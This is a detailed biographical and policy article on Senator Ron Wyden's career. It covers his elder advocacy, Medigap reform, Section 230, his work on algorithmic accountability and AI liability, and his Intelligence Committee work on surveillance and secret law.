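# Ron Wyden: career from the Oregon Gray Panthers to the Senate Finance Committee

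## From law school and the Gray Panthers to the Senate, 1971 to 1996

Ron Wyden, a Democrat, has represented Oregon in the US Congress since January 1981, first in the House of Representatives and, since February 1996, in the Senate. As of December 2026, he is 77 and the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes, tariffs and the large public health programmes. He will become its chair in January because Democrats won 54 of the 100 Senate seats in the November midterm elections, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026).

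The House has 435 voting members, who represent districts of roughly equal population and serve two-year terms. The Senate has two members from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president, and most of the work on a bill happens in committee. Each committee's chair comes from the majority party and decides which bills and hearings the committee takes up. The ranking member leads the minority side and usually becomes chair if the majority changes. A ranking member can question witnesses, draft bills and publish the minority staff's findings, but cannot set the agenda and needs votes from the other party to compel testimony. Wyden chaired the Finance Committee from February 2014 to January 2015 and from February 2021 to January 2025. He was its ranking member between those terms and has been again since January 2025. OPB's *6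 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) reports that he posted the single word "Subpoenas" on social media on election night in 2026.

Wyden began college in Santa Barbara on a basketball scholarship, then transferred to Stanford University, where he earned a degree in political science in 1971. In the summer of 1968 he drove for Wayne Morse, the Oregon senator who was one of only two to vote against the resolution that opened the way to full-scale war in Vietnam. Wyden calls Morse his mentor. Morse had just survived a primary challenge from Robert Duncan, a pro-war Democrat whom Wyden would later defeat. In November Morse lost his seat to Bob Packwood, the Republican Wyden later succeeded in the Senate.

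Wyden earned his law degree from the University of Oregon in 1974, according to *Meet Ron*, the official biography from his Senate office. *50 Years of Oregon Senior and Disability Policy and Advocacy* (Davis, 2020), a chronology on the state government's website, describes his status in 1975 inconsistently. Its introduction mistakenly describes him as a law student during that year's session of the Oregon legislature, while its 1975 entry correctly describes him as a recent graduate. After law school, Wyden taught gerontology, the study of ageing, at several Oregon universities.

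### The Oregon Gray Panthers

The Gray Panthers, which Maggie Kuhn founded in 1970, are a national network of local groups that campaigns against age discrimination. Wyden co-founded the Oregon chapter and by 1974 was running it with Ruth Heafner. The network deliberately brought old and young people together. At a Senate hearing in Portland in November 1975, Wyden said that his 81-year-old fellow convenor claimed to represent the young and left him to represent the old.

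Much of the chapter's work was investigating how institutions treated older people and telling newspapers what it found. After the 1975 legislative session, Wyden and Jim Davis, who later wrote the chronology, rated every legislator on votes that mattered to older Oregonians. In a productive session, lawmakers had put $1 million into Oregon Project Independence, which paid for services that let older people stay in their own homes, but bills to expand home care and regulate hearing-aid repair had failed. Wyden took the ratings to newsrooms himself and won coverage across the state. Davis is describing his own work here, and his chronology is an advocate's account throughout, but it draws on newsletters and minutes from the time.

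The chapter also helped to set up a drug co-operative in Lane County, and Wyden told the senators that older people saved 30 to 50 percent on prescriptions there. From 1977 to 1979 he directed Oregon's legal services for the elderly, a federally funded post in which he co-ordinated free legal help across the state. He was a lawyer by training but has never belonged to the Oregon bar; his author's note from 1977 lists him as a member of Iowa's.

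In 1977 Governor Bob Straub named Wyden to the state board that examined and licensed nursing-home administrators. The nursing-home industry objected, and the state Senate rejected the appointment. Straub swore Wyden in anyway, and the dispute went to the Oregon Supreme Court, according to Davis. Wyden's official biography lists him as a member of the board from 1977 to 1979. In November 1978 Oregon voters added Senate confirmation of governors' appointees to the state constitution.

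The Panthers won their best-known victory on the same ballot. A denturist is a technician who makes and fits dentures. Under the existing law, patients had to go through a dentist, who ordered the dentures from the technician and added a fee. Older people wanted to buy direct. A bill to allow this passed the Oregon House in 1977 by 34 votes to 25 but failed in the Senate by three. Its supporters then gathered signatures to put the question to voters as Measure 5, listed in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (1978) as "Authorizes, Regulates Practice of Dental Technology". Dentists argued that technicians lacked the clinical training to spot disease in the mouth, including cancer, and that patients who skipped the dentist would miss the examination. The objection had substance, and the measure partly met it by requiring denturists to hold a licence. Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1978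 ballot measures* gives the result as 704,480 to 201,463, or 78 percent in favour. Wyden was one of several campaigners, and Davis gives the leading roles in the 1977 bill to Hayes Beall, Ken Cooper and himself.

### Medigap insurance, from a state form to a federal law

Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, has never covered all of its patients' medical costs. Patients owe an initial amount, the deductible, and a share of many later charges. In the 1970s they also paid in full for most prescription drugs, dental care, hearing aids and glasses. In his Portland testimony, which appears in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Future Directions in Social Security* (1976), Wyden cited the committee's finding that Medicare covered only 38 percent of older people's medical costs. He brought David Brown, a retired school custodian with an income of about $400 a month,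 whose wife had died that August after nine months in hospital. Brown owed the hospital about $15,000 and, Wyden said, owed his doctors another $30,000.

Private insurers sold policies, which came to be known as Medigap, to fill the gaps in Medicare. Wyden told the senators that about 40 percent of older Oregonians had no money left for one after paying for food, rent and utilities. Those who could afford a policy got contracts with sentences 150 words long, and often learned what wasn't covered only when a bill arrived.

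Unreadable contracts made it easy for agents to sell older people policies they didn't need. At a later hearing, printed as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Medi-Gap* (1978), Senator Lawton Chiles read out a letter from an 87-year-old widow to the Wisconsin insurance commissioner. Six agents had sold her 19 policies from nine companies in little more than a year, at a cost of $3,726. Most of the cover overlapped, so the extra policies were close to worthless to her, but every sale earned an agent a commission. Her case was extreme, but buying private cover was common. Almost 63 percent of Americans over 65 had some private hospital insurance in 1975, yet private cover paid only 5 percent of older people's health costs.

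That hearing record reprints Wyden's law review article on the subject, *Public Regulation of Private Supplements to Medicare and Medicaid in Oregon*. The article, published in spring 1977, describes a campaign from the previous year. On 14 May 1976, two clients of a legal aid office and five organisations, including the Gray Panthers, petitioned Oregon's insurance commissioner for a new rule. Anyone selling a Medicare supplement would have to give the customer a one-page summary of what Medicare covered, with blanks for the agent to fill in what the policy would add. A second form would do the same for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Wyden and the petitioners' attorney, Steven Goldberg, drafted the forms from a Pennsylvania model. The rule needed no new legislation because an Oregon statute already let the commissioner decide what information agents must provide.

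The commissioner's office refused even to hold a hearing. Its refusal letter was more useful than the petition, because newspapers that had ignored the proposal reported the refusal. Governor Straub, who could replace the commissioner, let it be known that the two had been in touch. Between 400 and 500 older people came to Salem for a hearing on 1 September, some carrying magnifying glasses to protest small print. Grace Lepray, 86, testified that one agency had sold her four policies with identical coverage.

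Few insurers wanted to argue in front of that crowd, but several wrote in afterwards, and some of their points were not self-serving. Pacific Northwest Life thought that explaining Medicare was the government's job. Wabash Life predicted that only honest agents would comply. Mutual of Omaha pointed out that a crooked agent could use a disclosure form signed by the customer as proof that he had explained everything.

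The commissioner adopted a rule in December 1976, and it took effect the following March. Wyden considered it a meaningful reform but objected that the form did not use large type and that the commissioner had removed a clause letting buyers cancel at any time and recover every premium if the agent had not supplied the form. He thought the worst defect was that the form blurred the difference between skilled nursing homes, where Medicare paid the full cost for the first twenty days, and intermediate ones, where it paid nothing. The article does not discuss another weakness in the published rule, which allowed an agent to hand over the form as late as the day the policy arrived, after the customer had agreed to buy. The buyer then had ten days to send the policy back.

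Disclosure of this kind relies on customers to compare policies and doesn't change the policies themselves. Congress went somewhat further in 1980 with an amendment by Senator Max Baucus of Montana, whom Wyden would succeed as Finance chair 34 years later. It set minimum standards for Medigap policies and made it a crime to knowingly sell someone a policy that duplicated coverage they already had. One standard required insurers to pay back in benefits at least 60 percent of premiums on individual policies and 75 percent on group policies, a share known as the loss ratio. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, testified on a House bill to tighten the rules and reported that about 66 percent of commercial insurers fell below the minimum on their group plans.

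Wyden was by then in the House, and the bill's main provisions became law that autumn as part of the 1990 budget act. The Medigap law limited insurers to ten standard packages of benefits, each built on the same core, so that buyers could compare companies on price. Sellers had to obtain a written statement of the insurance a customer already held, which made it much harder for them to claim they didn't know a new policy was a duplicate. Insurers had to renew policies as long as the customer paid. The Los Angeles Times article *New Law Rewrites Book on ‘Medigap’ Coverage* (1992) noted that companies had also turned away the people who most needed coverage because they needed it. The law barred insurers from refusing people aged 65 or over on grounds of health for six months after they joined the part of Medicare that pays for doctors.

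Congress compromised on price. The House bill would have raised the minimum loss ratios to 70 percent for individual policies and 80 percent for group policies, but the act set them at 65 and 75, leaving the group standard unchanged. The reform cost the Treasury almost nothing, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Medigap Insurance Reform Bill Likely to Pass Congress This Fall* noted before the vote, and that must have helped it through a budget negotiation.

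*Seniors*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, names him as the law's author. He was prominent enough for senators to want to hear from him, although he sat in the House; the Senate Finance Committee's *Medigap Insurance* (1990) lists him as a witness at a hearing that February. But many people shape the provisions of a budget act, and GAO's *Medigap Insurance* (1991), which reviewed the changes, was addressed to John Dingell and Pete Stark, who chaired the House panels responsible. It is probably fair to call Wyden the principal author, and he alone in Congress had been working on the problem since a petition in Salem.

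### The 1980 primary and the House inquiries

Wyden had reached Congress by beating a fellow Democrat. In 1979 he resigned from legal services to challenge Duncan, Morse's old opponent, who now represented the Third District, covering most of Portland. Few people thought he could win. In the May 1980 primary Wyden, then 31, took about 60 percent of the vote, beating Duncan by 55,818 votes to 37,132. Davis ranks his victory among the greatest upsets in Oregon's political history.

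Duncan was a moderate whose support for the Vietnam War had already hurt him with Oregon Democrats in the 1960s, and Portland had since moved further from his politics. He was also slow to take the challenge seriously. Wyden had spent six years working with older people, who vote in primaries more reliably than any other age group, and he had volunteers and press recognition before his campaign began. The district was so Democratic that the primary decided the election. Wyden won 71 percent of the vote in November and never fell below 70 percent in seven re-elections.

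In the House he kept using hearings much as the Panthers had used the one in Salem. He became chair of a subcommittee of the Small Business Committee, a low-profile post that gave him wide freedom to choose subjects. One was fertility treatment. In the late 1980s clinics advertised success rates that couples could not check, and some counted a positive pregnancy test as a success whether or not a baby was born. Wyden's subcommittee surveyed the clinics and published their answers. This led to a 1992 law, sponsored by Wyden, that has clinics report their results each year to the federal Centers for Disease Control for publication. The remedy resembles the Oregon insurance form and has a similar weakness, since a clinic that fails to report faces little penalty beyond being listed as not having reported.

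A second inquiry, in 1993, concerned the Scripps Research Institute in California, which did much of its research with federal grants. Scripps had agreed to give the Swiss drug company Sandoz first claim to nearly all its discoveries in return for $300 million over ten years. Wyden asked why a foreign company should have first claim to work that taxpayers had largely paid for. After the hearing, and objections from the National Institutes of Health, Scripps and Sandoz negotiated a smaller deal.

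The most famous hearing of Wyden's House career was held by Henry Waxman of California, who chaired the House health subcommittee. On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath. Wyden, a member of the panel, asked each man whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive, and all seven said they believed it was not. Within weeks newspapers were printing internal documents from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, in which its own lawyer had described nicotine as addictive three decades earlier. The Justice Department investigated possible perjury but never brought a charge. Wyden's wording had made the case weak, because a prosecutor would have had to prove what each executive privately believed. The testimony still hurt the companies in public opinion and in the lawsuits that followed.

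Republicans won the House that November, and in January 1995 Wyden lost his subcommittee chair.

### The special election of January 1996

In September 1995 the Senate Ethics Committee voted unanimously to recommend that the Senate expel Packwood. It had investigated him for sexual misconduct towards women who had worked for him or dealt with his office, and for tampering with diaries that the committee wanted as evidence. Packwood announced his resignation the next day. Wyden beat another Oregon congressman, Peter DeFazio, for the Democratic nomination to replace him. His Republican opponent was Gordon Smith, the president of the state Senate.

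Oregon ran the election entirely by post, the first time any state had filled a Senate seat that way. Officials sent every registered voter a ballot about three weeks ahead, and voters had until 30 January to return it. Campaigns could no longer save their best advertising for the final weekend, because some people had already voted by then. About two thirds of registered voters took part, a high turnout for a midwinter special election.

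Smith, who owned a frozen-vegetable company, put roughly $2 million of his own money into the race and outspent Wyden. Trade unions and environmental groups paid for separate campaigns supporting Wyden. Both candidates ran harsh advertisements until Wyden announced, shortly before ballots went out, that he would stop.

Wyden won by 571,739 votes to 553,519, a margin of 18,220. He led by more than 89,000 votes in Portland's Multnomah County, much of which he had represented for fifteen years, and lost the rest of the state by about 71,000. No Democrat had won a Senate race in Oregon since Morse in 1962. The result was too close to show that postal voting favoured one party, and Smith won the state's other Senate seat in November, when Oregonians went back to polling places. Wyden took office on 6 February 1996, two days before President Bill Clinton signed the telecommunications act that contained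 Section 230, the liability shield for online services that Wyden had co-written in the House.

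## Technology law, from Section 230 to artificial intelligence

Wyden has long worked on the question of who should be held responsible when someone is harmed through a computer system. This is often hard to decide. The author of a false accusation may be anonymous, and the company that hosted it may never have read it. A landlord may turn people away on the advice of a program the landlord bought and doesn't understand. Wyden's work on the problem dates from 1995, when a New York judge gave online companies a reason to stop moderating what their users wrote.

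### Section 230

CompuServe, an early online service, hosted about 150 discussion forums. When a columnist on one of them attacked a competitor, the competitor sued CompuServe for libel. According to the digital-rights group EFF, a federal court ruled for CompuServe in 1991 because the company did not review the content of its forums. The court compared it to a bookshop, which isn't liable for every book on its shelves.

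Prodigy, a rival service, sold itself to families. It published rules of conduct, ran software that screened for offensive words and let volunteer leaders delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a state judge held that Prodigy's moderation had made it a publisher, as answerable for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. (Two of the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud, so the user had a point.)

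A service that removed nothing was now safer in court than one that tried to moderate what its users posted. Cox, a conservative Republican from California, calls this a "perverse incentive" in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*. *The Law That Keeps Twitter Free From Lawsuits* (Kosseff, 2019) reports that Cox and Wyden had lunch at the Capitol that year and wrote a bill together. The House adopted it in August by 420 votes to 4. The Senate preferred criminal penalties for exposing children to indecent material online, and Congress included both measures in the 1996 telecommunications act. The Supreme Court struck down most of the indecency rules the next year but left Section 230 in place.

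Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. It also shields a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Suppose a user of a review site falsely writes that a restaurant owner has a conviction for theft. The owner can sue the user, and can ask a court to order the site to hand over any information it has about the user's identity. But Section 230 prevents the owner from suing the site for carrying the post, even if its moderators read the accusation and left it up. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that a site keeps this protection after the victim complains, and other courts followed. The site has no protection if its own staff wrote the accusation, because the site then created the content. Section 230 also gives no defence against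 federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

Critics object most to Section 230's protection of services that ignore complaints. Matthew Herrick told the dating app Grindr dozens of times that a former boyfriend was running fake profiles in his name. About 1,100 men responded to the profiles, and many came to his home or workplace expecting sex. The profiles stayed up, and in 2019 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit, largely because of Section 230. Most businesses that ignored so many warnings would at least have had to defend their conduct at trial. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting the protection to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about.

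Wyden replies that whoever creates content should be responsible for it. He and Cox made this argument to the Supreme Court in Gonzalez v. Google, a lawsuit over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In their brief, described in Wyden's *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (2023), they argued that services were already recommending material in 1996 and that Section 230 covers recommendations too. They also listed things the law does not cover because they aren't publishing, such as Amazon's delivery of defective goods and a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed.

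The court decided Gonzalez and a companion case without interpreting Section 230. The plaintiffs lost because they could not show that the platforms had aided terrorism. Wyden and Cox (2023) took this as evidence that the law is a "convenient scapegoat", and added that platforms' right to moderate comes from the First Amendment. They also accepted that many companies deserve criticism for doing too little about illegal content. Their argument is right about those two cases but weaker against a case like Herrick's, in which the company knew what was happening and was probably best placed to stop it.

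In 2018 Congress made a large exception to Section 230. Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had carried advertisements for sex, some for trafficked children, and had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by victims. The new law opened sites to civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal offence to run a site to promote prostitution. The Senate passed it 97 to 2, with Wyden and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, against. Wyden warned that it would drive traffickers to darker parts of the internet and make sites afraid to moderate, since a site that looks for illegal material is more likely to know about it. Federal agents seized Backpage under older laws, five days before the president signed the new one. The Government Accountability Office later found that prosecutors had used the new offence in only one case by March 2021. This supports Wyden's doubts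 about whether the law was needed, but not his prediction about moderation.

### Taxes, copyright and the Senate hold

Wyden and Cox worked together again on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years, it barred states from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales in ways that they didn't tax sales in shops. States could still charge ordinary sales tax. Congress kept renewing the moratorium and made it permanent in 2016, and the few states that had kept older taxes on access eventually lost that revenue.

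Wyden faced a harder fight over copyright law. Many sites that offered pirated films operated abroad, where American courts could not easily reach them, so copyright owners wanted the companies that connected users to those sites to block access. In September 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act, or COICA, which would have let the attorney general obtain a court order against a site devoted to piracy. The order would have required internet providers to stop the site's domain name from working for their customers, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 19–0 in November, and Wyden announced that he would block it.

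He did so with a hold. The Senate passes most bills by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, and a hold is a senator's notice to the leaders that he will refuse it. The leaders can still proceed, but they need 60 votes to end debate, and each stage may take days of floor time. With only weeks left in the session, they let COICA expire. Wyden objects to holds only when they are secret. He and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had campaigned against secret holds since the 1990s, and in January 2011 the Senate voted 92 to 4 to make senators disclose their holds.

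Leahy tried again in May 2011 with the Protect IP Act, or PIPA, which extended the earlier bill's duties to search engines and let copyright owners sue directly. Wyden placed a hold on the bill the day the committee approved it, and Senate leaders did not schedule a vote until the following January. Meanwhile, network engineers warned that blocking site names would interfere with a new security system that checked whether web addresses led to the right place. A broader House bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act, drew many more opponents. On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day, and millions of people signed a petition on Google's home page. Senators who had co-sponsored PIPA withdrew their support within hours, and the leaders cancelled the vote two days later.

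PIPA would probably have passed in 2011 if it had reached a vote. Wyden's holds gave its opponents fourteen months from the first committee vote, and in that time the opponents persuaded those senators.

The bills' supporters included film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and several trade unions. They said that a judge would have to approve each order, that the targets were sites with little purpose except theft, and that piracy cost American jobs. They were right that existing law did little to stop the foreign sites. Wyden acknowledged this when he and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, proposed an alternative that would have cut off a pirate site's payments and advertising without blocking its domain name.

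### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Wyden has been much less protective of companies when their own conduct causes the harm. His Mind Your Own Business Act of 2019, which never passed, would have let people opt out of the tracking and sale of their personal data through a single national system. Executives who knowingly lied to the Federal Trade Commission about their company's privacy practices could have gone to prison for up to 20 years. In his intelligence work, Wyden has also scrutinized government purchases of the same kind of data.

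In April 2019, Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act with Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke. The privacy group EPIC (2025) has supported it since then. The first version would have required large companies to study their riskier automated systems but let them keep the results private. Later versions added reports to the FTC and a public register. "AI is making choices, today, about who gets hired for a job," Wyden said in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

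The current version is S. 2164, printed as the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). It applies to "critical decisions", which affect a person's access to, or the cost or terms of:

- education, employment or essential utilities
- family planning or healthcare
- financial or legal services
- housing, including rentals
- anything else that the FTC decides is comparably important.

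The bill covers a company that uses an automated system in such decisions if the company has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, is worth more than $250 million, or uses identifying data on more than a million people, households or devices for these systems. For a company that supplies a system to one of those businesses, the thresholds are $5 million in receipts or $25 million in value. The bill applies only to companies under the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction, which excludes banks and airlines.

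An impact assessment is the company's continuing study of how the system affects people. The company would describe the process that the system replaces, including its known faults, and consult people inside and outside the business. It would record where the data came from and test privacy and accuracy before and after the system goes into use. It would compare results by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics where it has the information. It would have to try to reduce any serious harm it found and explain why any remained.

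Suppose a landlord that collects $80 million a year in rent buys a tenant-screening program from a software company with sales of $8 million. The program uses credit, eviction and criminal records to score each applicant out of 100, and the landlord rejects anyone below 60. The bill would cover both companies, the landlord because of its size and the software company because it sells to a landlord of that size. Before using the program, the landlord would assess how it chose tenants in the past and whether the scores predict who pays the rent. If tests showed that 70 percent of white applicants pass but only 50 percent of Black applicants do, and that much of the gap comes from eviction cases that courts had dismissed, the landlord would have to try to fix this, perhaps by having the software company leave out dismissed cases. If a gap of eight points remained, the landlord would have to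 explain why it had left that gap in place.

Each company would send the FTC a summary before the program went into use and another every year. The summaries would cover the test results, including differences between groups, and the harms found, but the companies could keep the full assessments private. The FTC would publish yearly statistics and lessons without naming companies, and run a searchable public register. A rejected applicant could look up the landlord there and find what the program decides, where its data came from if known, and a link to any appeal process. She might not find the 20-point gap, because the register would not have to include test results. The landlord would have to assess whether it offers an appeal, but would not have to offer one. The FTC and state officials could sue over violations, but the bill would not give her a right to sue.

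Older laws already cover some of these cases. SafeRent, a screening company, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a lawsuit by Massachusetts renters, who said its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. But the renters had to sue without knowing how the score worked. The bill would put some of that evidence on file with a regulator before anyone had to sue. Like the Oregon insurance form of 1976, it relies mainly on disclosure.

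Opponents have two main objections, cost and vagueness. Companies would have to test continually, consult outsiders and keep records for three years after retiring a system, and $5 million in sales is a low threshold for that much work. The bill does require the FTC to consider the burden on companies, and the FTC could accept incomplete reports. The vagueness is harder to defend. The bill defines an "automated decision system" as any process that uses computation to produce a result on which someone bases a decision, which could include a spreadsheet. Many of the duties apply only "to the extent possible", and the FTC would have to define what counts as affecting a person's access or terms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also objected to the 2019 version because it singled out automated decisions even though people who make the same decisions are biased too. The 2025 text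 partly addresses that objection by requiring companies to compare new systems with the processes they replace.

In September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) showed the bill still before the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had been since Wyden introduced it on 25 June 2025. Wyden does not sit on that committee. The bill has seven co-sponsors, all Democrats, compared with eleven when he introduced the 2023 version. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and even if the next Congress passed it at once, its duties might not take effect for four years.

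### Chatbots, state laws and data centres

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for content that others provided, so whether it covers AI depends on who creates a chatbot's answer. Wyden and Cox say the company does, because the law excludes anyone who helps create or develop content "even in part". The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* argues the opposite, noting that courts have applied the protection to Google's summaries of search results because these derive from other people's pages, and that a chatbot also forms its answers from other people's material.

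That comparison is somewhat persuasive when a chatbot repeats a sentence from a website and links to it, but much less so when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, since no other person supplied the accusation. Wyden's reading seems better for most generated text and images, but courts will decide, and they need not follow what legislators say decades later about a law they wrote.

Wyden applied his reading of Section 230 to "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images. In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot, Grok, to make such pictures of women and, reportedly, of children. Wyden told Gizmodo, for its article *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*, that companies should be "fully responsible" for what their chatbots generate, and that states should act if the Justice Department would not. That month he and two other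 Democratic senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The request was for the companies to enforce their own rules, unlike the laws he had opposed, which forced companies to cut off websites.

He has also opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget bill. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1, with Wyden in the majority, to remove a softened version. Scenic America's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Remove AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) credits the vote to Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell. Wyden's own Algorithmic Accountability Act would leave state and local laws in force. Yet Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and the tax moratorium also limited the states. Wyden accepted such limits when he thought state courts and legislatures might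 stifle a young industry, but he evidently does not think AI companies need the same protection.

Apart from an inquiry into chip exports that he has pursued from the Finance Committee, Wyden's latest dispute over AI concerns data centres. On 30 September 2026 he introduced S. 5658, which would ban the development, sale or transfer of federal public land for new ones. *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Wyden, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration was considering the transfer of more than 17,000 acres in six western states. It also cites a proposed site near Hermiston in eastern Oregon. He objects that data centres use up water and raise electricity bills. By November, government records showed proposals for at least 17 data-centre campuses on public land, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger,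 2026), a release from a conservation group that opposed the projects.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) would make it easier to get permission for power lines, pipelines and other large projects. Wyden offered his ban as an amendment. When the senators managing the bill left it off the list of amendments for a vote, he and Jeff Merkley, Oregon's other senator, refused on 18 November to agree to a timetable. Wyden blamed Republicans for blocking "a simple vote". Supporters of the bill said that it would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that the bill would help data centres in some ways, as opponents said, but would not be purely beneficial to them.

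Wyden's refusal worked like his hold on COICA, but this time the bill's managers had the votes and were ready to use them. The Senate passed BAAJA the next day by 62 votes to 33, and the House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176 (Groetzinger, 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). President Trump signed it two days later, without Wyden's amendment.

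## Intelligence Committee work on surveillance and secret law

Wyden joined the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2001. Most of his earlier campaigns had depended on publicity, but most of what he learns on the committee is classified, and he may not repeat it publicly. He has never chaired the committee, so he has not controlled its hearings, but he is the longest-serving member of either chamber's intelligence committee, as he noted in an April 2026 letter to colleagues (Wyden, 2026).

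### What members may learn and what they may say

The Senate created the Intelligence Committee in 1976, after an investigation found that the intelligence agencies had spied illegally on Americans. Federal law requires the president to keep it and its House counterpart "fully and currently informed", although he can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Members read documents and question officials in secure rooms.

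A member who wants classified information made public can ask the executive branch to declassify it, or ask the committee to vote for its release. If the president objects to the committee's vote, the full Senate decides. A member who ignores these steps and reveals a secret on the Senate floor is safe from prosecution, because the Constitution's speech or debate clause protects what legislators say there. The Senate can still remove him from the committee, censure him or expel him. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected him, and the Senate did not punish him.

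Wyden accepts that agencies must hide whom they watch and how, but he objects to what he calls secret law, a classified government interpretation of a public statute. Suppose a published law lets police search cars "near" a crime, and a court secretly rules that the whole state is near. Police can protect an operation by hiding which car they will search tonight, but if the ruling is hidden too, voters will think the law is much narrower than the one police apply. Officials reply that operational details and legal interpretations are hard to separate in practice, because disclosing an interpretation can reveal to a target what an agency is able to collect.

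### The Patriot Act and Total Information Awareness

In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Wyden voted for the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers and passed the Senate 98 to 1. Little more than a year later, he was trying to stop another response to the attacks.

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research programme to search many government and commercial databases at once for signs of terrorist planning. Its director, John Poindexter, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. Because terrorists are so rare, most of the people the software flagged would probably be innocent. Even if it correctly cleared 99.9 percent of 200 million innocent people, it would wrongly flag 200,000 of them.

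In January 2003 the Senate adopted Wyden's amendment to bar the Pentagon from using Total Information Awareness on Americans without permission from Congress. That July he and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota publicised a related plan for a market in which traders could bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, Poindexter resigned in August, and Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness in September. Some of the research continued in secret for foreign intelligence.

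The Pentagon had described Total Information Awareness on a public website, so Wyden could quote its plans when arguing against the programme, but he had no similar public description of the telephone-records programme to quote.

### The telephone-records programme

The Patriot Act's business-records provision, Section 215, let the FBI seek orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for "any tangible things". The court sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. When Congress renewed the act in March 2006, it required the FBI to show "reasonable grounds to believe" that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most people who read the provision would have pictured an agent asking for a suspect's hotel bills. Wyden was one of ten senators who voted against the renewal.

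Two months later the court accepted a far broader reading. The government argued that it could find unknown terrorists' contacts only by searching a complete set of call records, so every record was relevant even though almost none concerned a suspect. Large phone companies then gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls, but not the conversations. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each phone had 100 different contacts, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

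In May 2011, when the provision was about to expire, Wyden told the Senate that there were almost two Patriot Acts, and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. When Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law, he said, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He could not say what the interpretation was. Senators could read a classified explanation in a secure room, which gave the government some grounds for saying that Congress had consented. The Senate voted 72 to 23 to renew the provision for four years.

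### The exchange with James Clapper

In July 2012 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a hackers' conference that it was "absolutely false" that the agency kept dossiers on millions of Americans. Wyden considered this misleading. On 11 March 2013 his staff sent a question on the subject to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence.

At an open hearing the next day, Wyden quoted Alexander and asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". "No, sir," Clapper said. "It does not?" Wyden asked. "Not wittingly," Clapper replied, adding that the agency might collect some inadvertently. Wyden's office later gave Clapper a chance to amend his answer, but he did not change it.

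On 5 June *The Guardian* published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records. Clapper told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous" because he had not been thinking of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since someone choosing the least untruthful answer must have the truth in mind. His general counsel said that Clapper had not seen the question in advance, although his office had received it. The Justice Department never charged him.

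Snowden later described Clapper's testimony as "sort of the breaking point". The testimony may have hardened his decision to leak, but it cannot have prompted the leak, because he had already contacted a journalist in December 2012.

The leak led to the reform that Wyden had wanted. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and in June Congress ended it. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number. Congress also required the government to review the surveillance court's significant rulings for public release.

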